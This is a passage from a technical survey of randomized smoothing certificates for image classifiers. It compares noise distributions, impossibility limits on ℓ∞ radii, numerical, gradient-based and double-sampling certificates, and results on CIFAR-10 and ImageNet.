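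The main limit can be proved without assuming that the noise coordinates are independent. Suppose the noise is symmetric about zero and its coordinates are added up with plus and minus signs. Averaged over all the sign patterns, the mean square of the sum is dσ², so at least one pattern has a mean square of at most dσ². A classifier that puts a threshold on that signed sum gives the same bound. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 at ρ = 0.9 therefore requires σ of at least 0.78 on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 on ImageNet, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1. These figures apply to confident votes, which the cotype proof does not cover.

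Uniform noise has stricter limits, and they do not depend on ρ. For uniform noise on a cube, the ℓ∞ radius is below 2√3σ/d, which is about a seventh of one step on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. For uniform noise on an ℓ1 ball of radius b, Kumar and colleagues prove a limit of 2b/d in every norm and describe its dependence on d as even worse than the Gaussian's. The comparison holds at fixed b, where the noise per value also shrinks as 1/d. If the variance per value instead matches the Gaussian's, b is about σd/√2 and the limit is about 1.41σ in any dimension, which is too large to be informative about ℓ∞ attackers.

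A noise family with a small radius at a given ρ could still do well if the base classifier reached a higher ρ under that noise. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 for each of several generalised Gaussian shapes and noise levels. On the image with the median certificate, ρ depended on the noise's variance and hardly at all on its shape.

### Can the noise grow with the image?

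Kumar and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 images at 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels and confirmed that larger images tolerate more noise. At σ = 0.12, the networks were so much more accurate at higher resolution that the certified ℓ_p radii increased with the dimension d, even for p above 2.

Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels and raised σ in proportion to √d. The curves of certified ℓ∞ accuracy stayed similar, which they took as support for a radius proportional to σ/√d. The networks also stayed accurate under the extra noise, as one would expect when the extra pixels contain no new information.

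Real high-resolution benchmarks behave differently because their classes are harder to tell apart. Kumar and colleagues compared median certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at σ = 0.25. The ℓ2 radius was not much larger on ImageNet, so the ℓ∞ radius fell almost as fast as 1/√d. The two datasets differ in task as well as dimension, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of d, but it is closer to what an operator would face.

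### The scale in pixel values

For Gaussian noise, the converted radius R/√d is also the largest ℓ∞ radius that ρ alone can certify. If the base classifier's decision boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to a shift that changes every value equally, the smoothed prediction can change as soon as the shift exceeds R/√d per value. With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.99, the ℓ2 radius R is 1.163, so the ℓ∞ radius is 1.163/√d.

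| | Values per image | ℓ∞ radius from an ℓ2 radius of 1.163 | ℓ2 radius needed for 2/255 | ℓ2 radius needed for 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 5.35/255 | 0.43 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 0.76/255 | 3.04 | 12.17 |

Blum and colleagues report that computer vision researchers have mostly studied ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 and 16/255. With 100,000 noisy copies, the Gaussian radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ even when every copy gets the same label, so certifying 8/255 on ImageNet requires σ of at least 3.2.

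Gaussian smoothing can still certify small ℓ∞ radii on small images. Blum and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images with an extra penalty for predictions that change under attack, then divided its ℓ2 radii by √d to get ℓ∞ radii. The network certified 62.6% of test images at 2/255, with 78.8% accuracy on clean images. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), also with Gaussian smoothing, had reached 60.8%, and none of the other methods in their comparison exceeded 54.0%. On ImageNet, the 2019 paper reports a certified accuracy of 20% at an ℓ2 radius of 3.0, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius just under 2/255. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still obtains small ℓ∞ radii and attributes them to the theoretical limits.

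### Ways around the limit

Yang and colleagues name two ways around these limits. One is to collect more information about the base classifier than ρ. The full-information certificate of Dvijotham and colleagues does this, but they describe it as 100 times slower than certificates that use only the vote. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) and *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) both cite the impossibility results as motivation for using more information. Later certificates measured the votes under a second noise distribution.

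Knowing how smooth the network is also helps. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) assumes a known bound L on how fast the base classifier's score can change per unit of distance. The worst-case score is then a ramp of width 1/L instead of a half-space's sharp edge, and the certified radius is never smaller than without the bound. The gain is slight unless L is low. With L = 1/σ, the maximum rate at which the smoothed score can change at an even vote falls by only about 4%.

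The other way is to use more than two classes, since the theorem covers only two. Current certificates bound the top two classes separately, so the limit applies to them as well. For Gaussian noise, using more classes seems unlikely to help much. In the worst case, the remaining classes can share the space between the half-spaces of the winner and the runner-up in any proportion, so knowing their vote shares cannot enlarge the radius.

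Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension d before adding noise, for example with principal component analysis or an autoencoder. Kumar and colleagues recommend noise that depends on the input. The cotype theorem already covers this case, so input-dependent noise cannot improve the rate while keeping every pair of distant inputs distinguishable. It could still improve the constant, or make some distant inputs indistinguishable when a classifier doesn't need to tell them apart.

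## 2020–2024: which noise won on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The radius formulas let us compare noise families at the same ρ and σ, but a network may win more votes under one kind of noise than another, so finding which noise certifies the most images takes experiments with trained networks. Yang and colleagues ran these experiments in 2020 for about ten families, training a separate network for each family and noise level. They used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, both trained simply by adding noise to the images. They also tuned any shape parameter a family had, such as the power that sets the weight of the tail. They compared the upper envelopes at matched variance.

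### Cubes against ℓ1 attackers

The ℓ1 results, in per cent of test images certified, were clear:

| Data | Noise | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Laplace | 48 | 40 | 31 | 26 | 19 | 14 |
| ImageNet | Uniform on a cube | 55 | 49 | 46 | 42 | 33 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Laplace | 61 | 39 | 24 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform on a cube | 70 | 59 | 51 | 43 | 27 | 18 |

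Gaussian noise also did significantly worse than uniform noise. The gap between Laplace and uniform noise at the largest radii may be overstated, because the tests never used Laplace noise with σ above 1.5. Certifying an ℓ1 radius of 4.0 requires the top class to get 98.9% of the votes at σ = 1.5, but only 94.8% at σ = 2.5. A network trained with wider Laplace noise might have certified more than 3% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius. The limit on σ matters much less at a radius of 1.0, which some of the tested noise levels can certify with about 80% of the votes.

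After tuning, other cube-shaped noise with exponential or power-law tails roughly matched uniform noise but never beat it, as the theory predicts. Noise with ℓ1-ball superlevel sets and independent Pareto noise both did worse. Levine and Feizi (2021) later improved on uniform noise with splitting noise, which cuts each value's range at random points and gives the network only the interval that contains the value.

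### Certificate or training

Uniform noise could have won because its certificate is better at a given ρ, or because networks learn to classify images more easily under it. Yang and colleagues separated the two effects by changing the network. With a plain fully connected network, clean accuracy at each σ was the same for uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. Uniform noise still had the highest envelope, but by a smaller margin, which is roughly the certificate's contribution alone. With AlexNet, an early convolutional network, clean accuracy was much higher under uniform noise, and the advantage was even larger with the Wide ResNet. They concluded that most of the gain came from training.

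They then tried to find out why convolutional networks do better with uniform noise. They fixed a rotation of the 3,072-dimensional input space and applied it to either the images or the noise. The certificates no longer hold in either case, so they compared only clean accuracy. Uniform noise kept part of its advantage with rotated images but lost all of it with rotated noise.

The second result is expected from the central limit theorem. A rotation that mixes all the values turns each noise value into a weighted sum of thousands of independent ones. This sum is close to normal whatever the original noise family was, so the network receives almost the same noise in all three cases. The first result suggests that the distribution of noise at a single pixel matters even when the image has lost its spatial structure, and that convolutions on natural images amplify the effect.

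Kumar and colleagues found that ρ hardly depended on the shape of the noise, but their result covers only generalised Gaussian shapes and the image with the median certificate, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. If Yang and colleagues are right, the size of the uniform noise's lead depends on the architecture, and the 2020 figures may not carry over to non-convolutional networks, although the part of the lead that comes from the certificate would remain.

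### Spheres against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attackers

For ℓ2 attackers, the theory favours noise with spherical superlevel sets. Yang and colleagues tested three such alternatives to the Gaussian: uniform noise on a ball, an exponential family and a power law. The last two families include densities with a peak at the centre. After tuning, the best of the three only matched Gaussian noise.

Against ℓ∞ attackers on CIFAR-10, noise with spherical superlevel sets certified more images than noise shaped like a cube or an ℓ1 ball. This also agrees with the formulas, which give a Gaussian radius about 40 times the uniform one. No plausible difference in how well networks train could make up for that gap.

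### The gains from centre-weighted noise

*Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, by contrast, reported that noise families with more weight at the centre than Gaussian or Laplace noise certified more images against all three kinds of attacker. The table gives some of the results in per cent.

| Attacker | Data | Radius | Gaussian or Laplace | Centre-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 30 | 34 |
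| ℓ1 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41 | 42 |
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43 | 46 |
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 23 | 25 |
| ℓ2 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 37 | 39 |
| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 58 | 60 |
| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 25 | 32 |

Uniform noise on the cube remains ahead for ℓ1 despite the gains from centre-weighted noise. At a radius of 1.0, the centre-weighted noise certified 34% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 59% for uniform noise and 39% for the ordinary Laplace noise of Yang and colleagues. The two teams' Laplace networks differ by nine points at that radius, more than twice the gain from the new noise.

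The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ gains do conflict with the results of Yang and colleagues, and three differences between the experiments might explain why. One is the choice of networks. Zhang and colleagues used networks that other researchers had trained with Gaussian or Laplace noise, and changed the noise only at certification. If anything, this should have put the new noise at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues also tested networks on noise other than the kind used in training, hoping that noise with more mass near the centre would be easier to remove, but at σ = 0.5 every network had its best clean accuracy under its own training noise.

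The new noise also has an extra parameter, k, which sets how strongly it is concentrated near the centre. Zhang and colleagues tried five values of k against ℓ2 attackers on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.5, the certified accuracies were 43, 44, 46, 44 and 41% for k = 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000, compared with 43% for Gaussian noise. Their main table uses k = 500. If they chose k on the same images they report results for, the comparison slightly favours the new noise, though Yang and colleagues also tuned the shapes of their alternatives and found no gain.

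Sampling error also makes the new certificate slightly harder to obtain from the same votes. The extra confidence bound on the discrepancy raises the vote share needed for a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5 from 84.1% to about 84.8%.

The gain must then come from higher votes, and for ℓ2 there is little room for them. With k = 500, the shell is as far out as the Gaussian one but slightly thicker, so both short and long noise vectors become more common. If a network is never more accurate on an image when the noise vector is longer, switching to the new noise can recover at most about 2.6% of the votes that went to other classes, which is 0.4 of a percentage point for an image with 84% of the votes. Even with no sampling error in the discrepancy, this would certify less than half a per cent more of the CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported three per cent more.

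The ℓ∞ gains are harder still to explain. For this attacker they used k = 250 and penalised noise vectors with a large maximum. The variance per value equals that of the Gaussian, but the largest of the 3,072 values is typically about 2.6σ instead of 3.7σ. An attacker can exploit this:

1. Add the largest noise value to the smallest one. Under the mixed noise the two almost cancel, and the sum stays below about 0.032σ in 90% of noisy copies.
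2. Let the base classifier return the winning class whenever this sum is below 0.032σ, so that ρ = 0.9.
3. An attacker who adds r to every value raises the sum by 2r, so r = 0.016σ is enough to bring the vote down to 1/2.

The Gaussian ℓ∞ radius at ρ = 0.9 is 0.023σ, so the mixed noise certifies at most about 70% of that radius. Certifying 8/255 with σ = 1.0 takes 95.9% of the votes under Gaussian noise and at least 98% under the mixed noise. Certified accuracy could rise from 25% to 32% only if networks trained on Gaussian noise were much more reliable on noise that wasn't in their training.

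The same paper obtained no non-trivial ℓ∞ result on ImageNet with either noise, though this depends on what counts as non-trivial. Its Gaussian baseline certified 29% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius just under 1/255, but smoothing gave no useful guarantee at 8/255.

Shu and colleagues also tested centre-weighted noise, concentrating it much more strongly than Zhang and colleagues did. They trained networks on this noise, then certified the same networks with it and with Gaussian noise, using votes under a second distribution in both cases. Although the networks had been trained on the centre-weighted noise, Gaussian noise did better on ImageNet, certifying 38.0% of images against 35.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, and 21.5% against 18.8% at a radius of 2.0. Together with the results of Yang and colleagues, this makes the gains reported in 2020 look doubtful,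 and they are not a good reason to choose centre-weighted noise over Gaussian noise for ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

### Searching for the radius numerically

Comparisons like these require a new derivation for every pair of noise and attacker. Hong, Wang and Hong, in *UniCR* (2022), replaced the derivation with a numerical search that accepts any continuous noise density and any ℓp norm. The search looks for the shortest perturbation at which the worst-case base classifier no longer favours the winning class:

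1. Pick a direction for the perturbation and a trial length.
2. Draw noise, compute the likelihood ratio for each draw, and use the draws to find the threshold at which the worst-case classifier has the observed ρ.
3. Estimate the vote after the shift, and adjust the length by binary search until the winner and the runner-up tie.
4. Repeat for other directions with particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidates towards the best ones found so far. Report the smallest norm.

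Steps 1 to 3 trace a boundary in the space of perturbations, and this boundary does not depend on the attacker's norm. The search uses the norm only to measure the distance to the boundary. Certification takes less than 10 seconds per image, and the results are close to the known tight curves for Gaussian noise against ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attackers and for Laplace noise against ℓ1 attackers.

The method can also be used to find loose certificates. For independent Pareto noise, it gave larger radii than the differential method, which fits the earlier calculation that the differential certificate may miss up to a quarter of the true radius. The privacy radius of Lecuyer and colleagues was far smaller than the numerical radius.

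The numerical radius is an approximation, and it can be too large. A certificate has to be a lower bound on the distance to the nearest successful attack, but each direction the search tries gives an upper bound on the certifiable radius, because an attack of that length in that direction defeats the worst-case classifier. If the search misses the worst direction, it overstates the radius. This could happen with Laplace noise and an ℓ2 attacker, where the worst direction may lie between spreading the perturbation evenly and changing a single value. Hong and colleagues start the search from symmetric positions chosen for each norm, which should find the two extremes but may not find a mixture.

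They analyse the confidence of the certificate and the convergence of the search, but when comparing methods they label their radius "Approx. Tight" and those of Cohen and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues "Strictly Tight". They also tested their classifiers against a range of known attacks, and none succeeded inside the computed radius. This is weak evidence. Attacks on real networks often fail well beyond the certified radius, so a radius 10% too large would probably pass the test.

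### Is Gaussian noise optimal?

Because the method accepts any density, Hong and colleagues also used it to tune the noise. They scored each noise family by the area under its envelope of certified accuracy, and searched a grid of shape parameters for the largest area. They reported overall gains of up to 38.78% over earlier certified defences and concluded that Gaussian noise is not optimal against ℓ2 attackers, nor is Laplace noise against ℓ1 attackers.

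The claim about Laplace noise is correct but was no longer new by 2022. Uniform noise had already beaten Laplace noise by 9 to 20 points at an ℓ1 radius of 1.0, with a proved certificate. The claim about Gaussian noise can be read in two ways.

It could mean that some other noise has a larger ℓ2 radius at the same ρ and σ. For independent noise in high dimension, one can rule this out. Let every value have the same density, and let the attacker spread a shift of ℓ2 length R evenly over all d values. Each value then moves by only R/√d, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is close to normal. The vote falls to 1/2 at about

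R = Φ⁻¹(ρ)/√I,

where I is the Fisher information, the mean squared slope of the logarithm of the density of one noise value. By a standard inequality, I is at least 1/σ², with equality only for the normal distribution. So R cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(ρ). For Laplace noise, I = 1/b², which gives the radius bΦ⁻¹(ρ) from before. For density proportional to exp(−|z/s|⁴), the limit at σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9 is 0.547, compared with 0.641 for the Gaussian. A network would have to win 93% of the votes under this noise to match 90% under Gaussian noise.

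The claim could also mean that networks get enough extra votes under some other noise to make up for its smaller radius. No theorem excludes this, and the ℓ1 results show that the effect can be large. But the experiment of Hong and colleagues doesn't test it cleanly. Tuning the noise for the largest computed radius favours densities whose radius was overestimated because the search missed the worst direction, whereas the Gaussian radius comes from an exact formula. Adding networks with other noise scales also increases the area under the envelope, so both families need the same choice of scales. A fair test would prove a lower bound on the radius for the tuned density and compare it with Gaussian noise on a fine grid of σ.

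Hong and colleagues also tuned the noise separately for each test image, keeping the network's training noise fixed. The certificate for an image then holds for the smoothed classifier that uses that image's noise at every input. The tuning procedure might choose different noise for a nearby input, and the certificate does not cover that case.

### Changing the exponent of the Gaussian

Noise with spherical superlevel sets escapes the argument about independent values, so a better ℓ2 noise could still be among them. The most natural candidates are the densities proportional to exp(−½(‖z‖₂/s)^η), which Shu and colleagues call the exponential standard Gaussian. Their derivation shows why the radius hardly depends on η in high dimension:

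1. The quantity u = ½(‖z‖₂/s)^η follows a gamma distribution with mean d/η. For Gaussian noise on ImageNet, it is within 1% of its mean with a probability above 99.35%.
2. The length of the noise vector is therefore almost constant. With the variance matched, it is close to σ√d for every η, and one can treat the noise as a random point on a sphere of that radius.
3. The worst-case classifier cuts the sphere into two caps, with a boundary at right angles to the shift. After a shift of length R, its vote is 1/2 if the logarithm of the threshold on the likelihood ratio is about R²/(2σ²). The exponent η cancels in this step because (1 + ηx/d)^(2/η) is close to 1 + 2x/d when d is large.
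4. Measuring the same cap before the shift gives the vote needed to certify R:

ρ = Ψ(½ + R/(2σ√d)),

where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of the Beta distribution with both parameters equal to (d − 1)/2. This distribution has mean ½ and standard deviation 1/(2√d), and in high dimension it is nearly normal. The formula therefore converges to ρ = Φ(R/σ), which is the Gaussian certificate R = σΦ⁻¹(ρ).

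The argument holds only when d/η is much larger than R²/(2σ²). With η = 8 on CIFAR-10, d/η is 384, while R²/(2σ²) is 0.8 in the running example, so the condition is met. It fails when η is comparable with d. As η grows without limit, the density becomes uniform on a ball, which certifies a smaller radius than the Gaussian. Step 2 fails when η is very small, because the length of the noise vector varies by a fraction of about 1/√(ηd), which is 1.8% for η = 1 but 18% for η = 0.01.

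The certified accuracies also barely varied with η, so they give no reason to switch from the Gaussian, which has a simpler formula and is easier to sample.

### Training and denoisers

Improvements to the base classifier have raised ℓ2 results much more than new noise shapes have. At an ℓ2 radius of 3.0 on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 12% to 13% by reshaping the noise. In 2019, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* had already reached 20% at that radius with Gaussian noise, by training the network on perturbed images that fool the smoothed classifier. Training matters for ℓ1 as well. With uniform noise on ImageNet, Yang and colleagues gained six points at a radius of 1.0 and 14 points at 4.0 by rewarding stable predictions during training. Switching from Laplace to uniform noise added nine points at 1.0 and 11 at 4.0.

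Another approach leaves the classifier alone and puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of it. Together they serve as the base classifier, and the proof doesn't change because the certificate treats the base classifier as a black box. Yang and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Salman and others with the first use of smoothing to defend pretrained classifiers. Carlini and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, an image generator that removes Gaussian noise in steps, as the denoiser. They paired it with a strong pretrained classifier and certified 71% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues. Changing the shape of the noise had added one percentage point at that radius.

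Diffusion models are also a practical reason to keep using Gaussian noise. They learn to remove it at many levels, so one model works for every σ, whereas another noise shape would need its own denoiser. In 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues still used Gaussian noise on ImageNet. Their ordinary certificate reached 54.7% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues. Both used the same architecture, noise shape and formula, so the extra points must come from how the network was trained. Research on the noise itself in 2025 and 2026 has mostly varied its width between pixels or between inputs.

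## 2020–2024: certificates that use more than one probability

The worst base classifier for Gaussian noise is a half-space, and real decision regions rarely have that shape. Suppose that on CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.5, the base classifier returns the winning class at every point within 28.16 of the image and another class everywhere else. About 90% of Gaussian noise vectors are shorter than 28.16, so ρ = 0.9 and the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.641, as in the running example. But a shift of length R increases the typical noisy copy's distance from the original image only from 27.71 to √(27.71² + R²). This distance stays below 28.16 until R is about 5.0, so the true radius is nearly eight times the certified one.

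A ball and a half-space can have the same ρ, so distinguishing them requires a second measurement of the base classifier. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers tried using either the slope of the vote share or the vote share under a different noise.

### The gradient of the vote share

The vote share under Gaussian noise changes smoothly with the input, even though the base classifier's output jumps. Its gradient at x is the average of ε/σ² over all noisy copies, counting copies assigned to another class as zero, so the draws used to estimate ρ can also be used to estimate the gradient. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* uses this gradient along with ρ to compute the certificate.

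For a given ρ, the half-space has the steepest possible vote share. Its slope in the running example is 0.351, the growth rate found earlier for p = 0.1. A smaller measured gradient rules out the half-space. The worst remaining classifier against an ℓ2 attacker is a slab, which returns the winning class between two parallel planes. Let w₂ < w₁ be the positions of the planes in units of σ, measured from the input in the direction of the attack, and let n be the standard normal density. The planes have to match both measurements:

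Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = ρ and n(w₁) − n(w₂) = σ × (length of the gradient).

The certified radius is then R = σr, where r solves Φ(w₁ − r) − Φ(w₂ − r) = 1/2. (The paper prints the second equation with the opposite sign, which would give a half-space a negative radius.) For σ = 0.5 the radii are:

| Length of the gradient | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest possible | 0.127 | 0.641 | 1.163 |
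| half of that | 0.194 | 0.715 | 1.214 |
| zero | 0.340 | 0.822 | 1.288 |

The first row is the ordinary certificate. Using the gradient helps most when the vote is close. In the ball example, the gradient is zero by symmetry, and using this fact raises the certified radius from 0.641 to 0.822, still far below 5.0.

A large gradient also shows which directions are dangerous. The certified region is convex, and it reaches furthest along the gradient and least far in the opposite direction. This matters for ℓ1 attackers, whose worst shift changes a single input value. If the gradient has the largest possible length and all 3,072 of its entries have the same size, the base classifier must be a half-space, and changing one value moves the input towards its boundary only 1/55 as fast as the best ℓ2 attack does. The ℓ1 radius is therefore about 55 times the ℓ2 radius, whereas the two are equal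 when the certificate uses only ρ.

Estimating the whole gradient takes a number of draws proportional to d, about 10 billion for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. The ℓ2 certificate needs only the gradient's length, which takes far fewer draws. To estimate the length, one splits the draws into two halves, estimates the gradient from each and takes the inner product of the two estimates. The errors in different coordinates are independent and largely cancel, so the number of draws only has to grow with √d. The ℓ1 certificate also needs the largest entry, which takes few draws too. The ℓ∞ certificate needs the sum of the absolute entries, which again takes a number of draws proportional to d.

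The experiments reused the networks of Cohen and colleagues, with 200,000 draws per CIFAR-10 image and 1.25 million per ImageNet image. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, each ImageNet image would take about 23 minutes. Certified accuracy rose significantly against ℓ1 attackers and against ℓ2 attackers who may change only the red channel. Uniform noise gave better ℓ1 results but does poorly in ℓ2, so the Gaussian network with the gradient certificate was the better choice for a defender facing both attackers. The gain against ordinary ℓ2 attackers was marginal, probably because the measured gradients were often close to the largest possible. A gradient half that size would add 11% to the radius at ρ = 0.9. With 4 million draws per image, the ℓ∞ radii on CIFAR-10 were also slightly larger than the best that ρ alone can certify.

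Levine and colleagues published *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* in the same year. According to Li and colleagues (the team behind double sampling, not the Rényi bound), it also relies on the size of the gradient. They describe the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ gains of both methods as marginal and say the methods usually use around a million draws, compared with the customary 100,000.

Under Gaussian noise, the Taylor series of the vote share at x converges to the vote share everywhere, so the derivatives at x together determine the smoothed classifier exactly. Estimating all of them would take infinitely many measurements, and in practice nobody has used derivatives beyond the gradient.

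### A second noise distribution

In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li and colleagues measure the winning class's vote share under two noise distributions, the smoothing distribution P with density q and a second distribution Q with density q₂. The share under P is A (the ρ of the earlier sections), and the share under Q is B. The smoothed classifier uses only P. Q appears only in the proof, so one can choose a different Q for each image without weakening the guarantee.

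The guaranteed vote after a shift δ is the solution of the problem of Zhang and colleagues with one more constraint:

minimise E_P[h(z + δ)] over all h with values in [0, 1], subject to E_P[h(z)] = A and E_Q[h(z)] = B.

The dual works as before, but has a multiplier for each constraint. The worst h is 1 wherever q(z − δ) is below λ₁q(z) + λ₂q₂(z), and 0 elsewhere. If λ₁ and λ₂ give this h the vote share A under P and B under Q, the dual is exact for this δ. The threshold on the likelihood ratio is now λ₁ + λ₂q₂(z)/q(z), which varies with z instead of being constant.

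The simplest choice of Q is P with every noise vector longer than some length T removed. Then q₂ is a constant multiple of q inside the ball of radius T and zero outside it, so the worst classifier has one threshold inside the ball and another outside. A and B determine how the votes divide between short and long noise vectors, and computing the certificate amounts to solving the old problem separately for each group.

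If the ball coincides with the region where the base classifier returns the winning class, A and B determine the classifier. In the opening example with T = 28.16, B is 1, so the classifier returns the winning class everywhere in the ball. The ball has probability 90% under P, which equals A, so the classifier returns the winning class nowhere outside it. The certified radius is therefore the true one, 5.0. Li and colleagues prove this for any two-class base classifier and any Q that covers exactly one class's region. With C classes, C − 1 extra distributions are enough. Nobody knows the decision region of a real network this precisely.

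### Computing the certificate

For a truncated Q, two binary searches find the multipliers. The vote share inside the ball determines the inner threshold, and the remaining votes determine the outer one. For noise with spherical superlevel sets, the level-set method of Yang and colleagues reduces the remaining probabilities to one-dimensional integrals. An outer binary search then finds the largest R for which the guaranteed vote stays above 1/2, rounding every numerical error in the direction that keeps the certificate valid.

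Sampling gives only intervals for A and B, and a smaller B is not always worse. For each A, the ordinary worst classifier would produce a particular value of B. At that value the second measurement adds nothing, and the gain grows as B moves away from it in either direction. Li and colleagues therefore look within the two intervals for the pair that gives the lowest guaranteed vote. They proved that this vote is a convex function of A and B, so they can find the pair from two ordinary Neyman–Pearson calculations.

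The method divides the usual 100,000 draws equally between P and Q and allows each interval a failure probability of 0.0005. Sampling took about 200 seconds per ImageNet image, and the extra calculation took about 3 seconds.

Sampling error reduces the gain. Even if all 50,000 draws from Q agree, the guaranteed lower bound on B is only 0.99985. In the opening example, the rival could then occupy a small cap inside the ball, on the side the attacker moves towards. The certified radius falls from 5.0 to about 1.7, which is still more than two and a half times the ordinary radius.

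### The concentration condition

Li and colleagues asked whether the extra measurement could stop the ℓ∞ radius from shrinking with d. Their result assumes that the base classifier satisfies a concentration condition. For p between 0 and 1, let T be the length that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ stays below with probability p. The condition holds at x if the classifier returns the correct class with probability 1 when the noise added to x is shorter than T.

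The smoothing noise also has to change. They use the generalised Gaussian of Zhang and colleagues, with the density written as ‖z‖^(−2k) exp(−‖z‖²/(2s²)) and the scale s chosen to match the variance. They take k so close to d/2 that d − 2k is at most 30. The length of the noise vector then varies as much as that of a Gaussian in at most 30 dimensions, though its root mean square is still σ√d. For sufficiently large d, the certified ℓ2 radius is then at least 0.02σ√d. The argument runs as follows:

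1. Let Q be the smoothing noise truncated at T. By the condition, B = 1.
2. Assume the worst outside the ball, so that the winning class gets no votes there. Its vote after the attack is then at least the probability that a shifted noisy copy lands inside the ball.
3. In high dimension, a shift is nearly at right angles to almost every noise vector. It changes a length ℓ to about √(ℓ² + R²), and the copy stays inside if ℓ² is below T² − R².
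4. For large d, T is close to σ√d whatever p is. With R = 0.02σ√d, every noise vector with ℓ² below 0.98σ²d stays inside.
5. The distribution of ℓ² is skewed, with a median below its mean of σ²d. For every d − 2k up to 30, more than half of the noise has ℓ² below 0.98σ²d, so the winning class keeps its majority.

Dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, which doesn't depend on image size. At σ = 0.5 it is about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale. For images, the ℓ2 radius can't grow faster than √d, because two images with values between 0 and 1 are never more than √d apart in ℓ2. The proof requires d to be at least 25,000, which covers ImageNet but not CIFAR-10.

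Step 5 fails for ordinary Gaussian noise, whose length hardly varies. Li and colleagues prove that no method can certify a radius proportional to √d for this noise, because the smoothed classifier itself may not be that robust. For example, the ball classifier's true radius grows only as d^(1/4), from 5.0 on CIFAR-10 to about 13 on ImageNet, which has 49 times as many values. The thick shell that Zhang and colleagues recommended gains little when only ρ is known, but it helps once the concentration condition rules out half-spaces.

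### Why the 2020 limits still stand

The impossibility theorems apply to certificates that hold for every base classifier with a given ρ, and their worst cases are threshold classifiers or similar ones. The direction of spherical noise is independent of its length, so a threshold classifier that loses 10% of the votes overall also loses about 10% inside any ball that fits the condition. This makes B ≈ 0.9 instead of 1, and the double-sampling certificate is then hardly stronger than the ordinary one. The √d result therefore applies to a smaller class of base classifiers, and the old limits still hold for the others.

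Sampling again limits the certified radius. Fifty thousand unanimous draws from Q cannot exclude a rival class that holds 0.00015 of the noise in the ball. If that share is a cap on one side, the cap's edge is about 3.6σ from the centre, and a shift of that length gives the rival half of the votes. So these draws alone cannot certify more than about 3.6σ, however large the image. For ImageNet with σ = 1, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would require proving that the rival's share is below roughly 10⁻³⁴. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling error quickly suppresses the √d growth. In their simulations with A = 0.6, the method still certified a larger radius than the ordinary certificate, and the gap widened with more draws.

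### How far real networks meet the condition

Li and colleagues tested the condition on an ImageNet network from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, trained with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5. Of 100 test images, they kept the 89 that the network classified correctly without noise. For each image, they drew 1,000 random perturbations at each of a series of lengths spaced 10 apart. For most images, the network was almost always correct up to some length and almost always wrong beyond it. They concluded that a significant share of images may satisfy the condition.

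However, a thousand draws are too few to tell a rival share of zero from one of 0.1%. Read strictly, the condition cannot hold for a good classifier. With σ = 0.5, the ball on ImageNet has a radius of about 194, equivalent to an average change of 0.5 in every value, and it contains many photographs of other objects. A network that recognises those photographs violates the condition in a region around each of them. Random noise would practically never hit these regions, but a certified radius proportional to √d requires the rival's share of the ball to shrink exponentially with d. When Li and colleagues let the share shrink more slowly in simulations, the certified radius still grew with d, but more slowly than √d.

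The networks met the condition less well on CIFAR-10 and MNIST than on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a narrower version of the smoothing noise was a better Q, such as σ = 0.4 when the smoothing σ was 0.5. The table gives certified accuracies in per cent for networks trained on generalised Gaussian noise. "Consistency" is a training method that rewards stable predictions.

| Data and training | Certificate | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
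|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, noise only | ordinary | 47.0 | 33.2 | 13.7 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet, noise only | double sampling | 48.4 | 35.3 | 18.7 | 5.7 |
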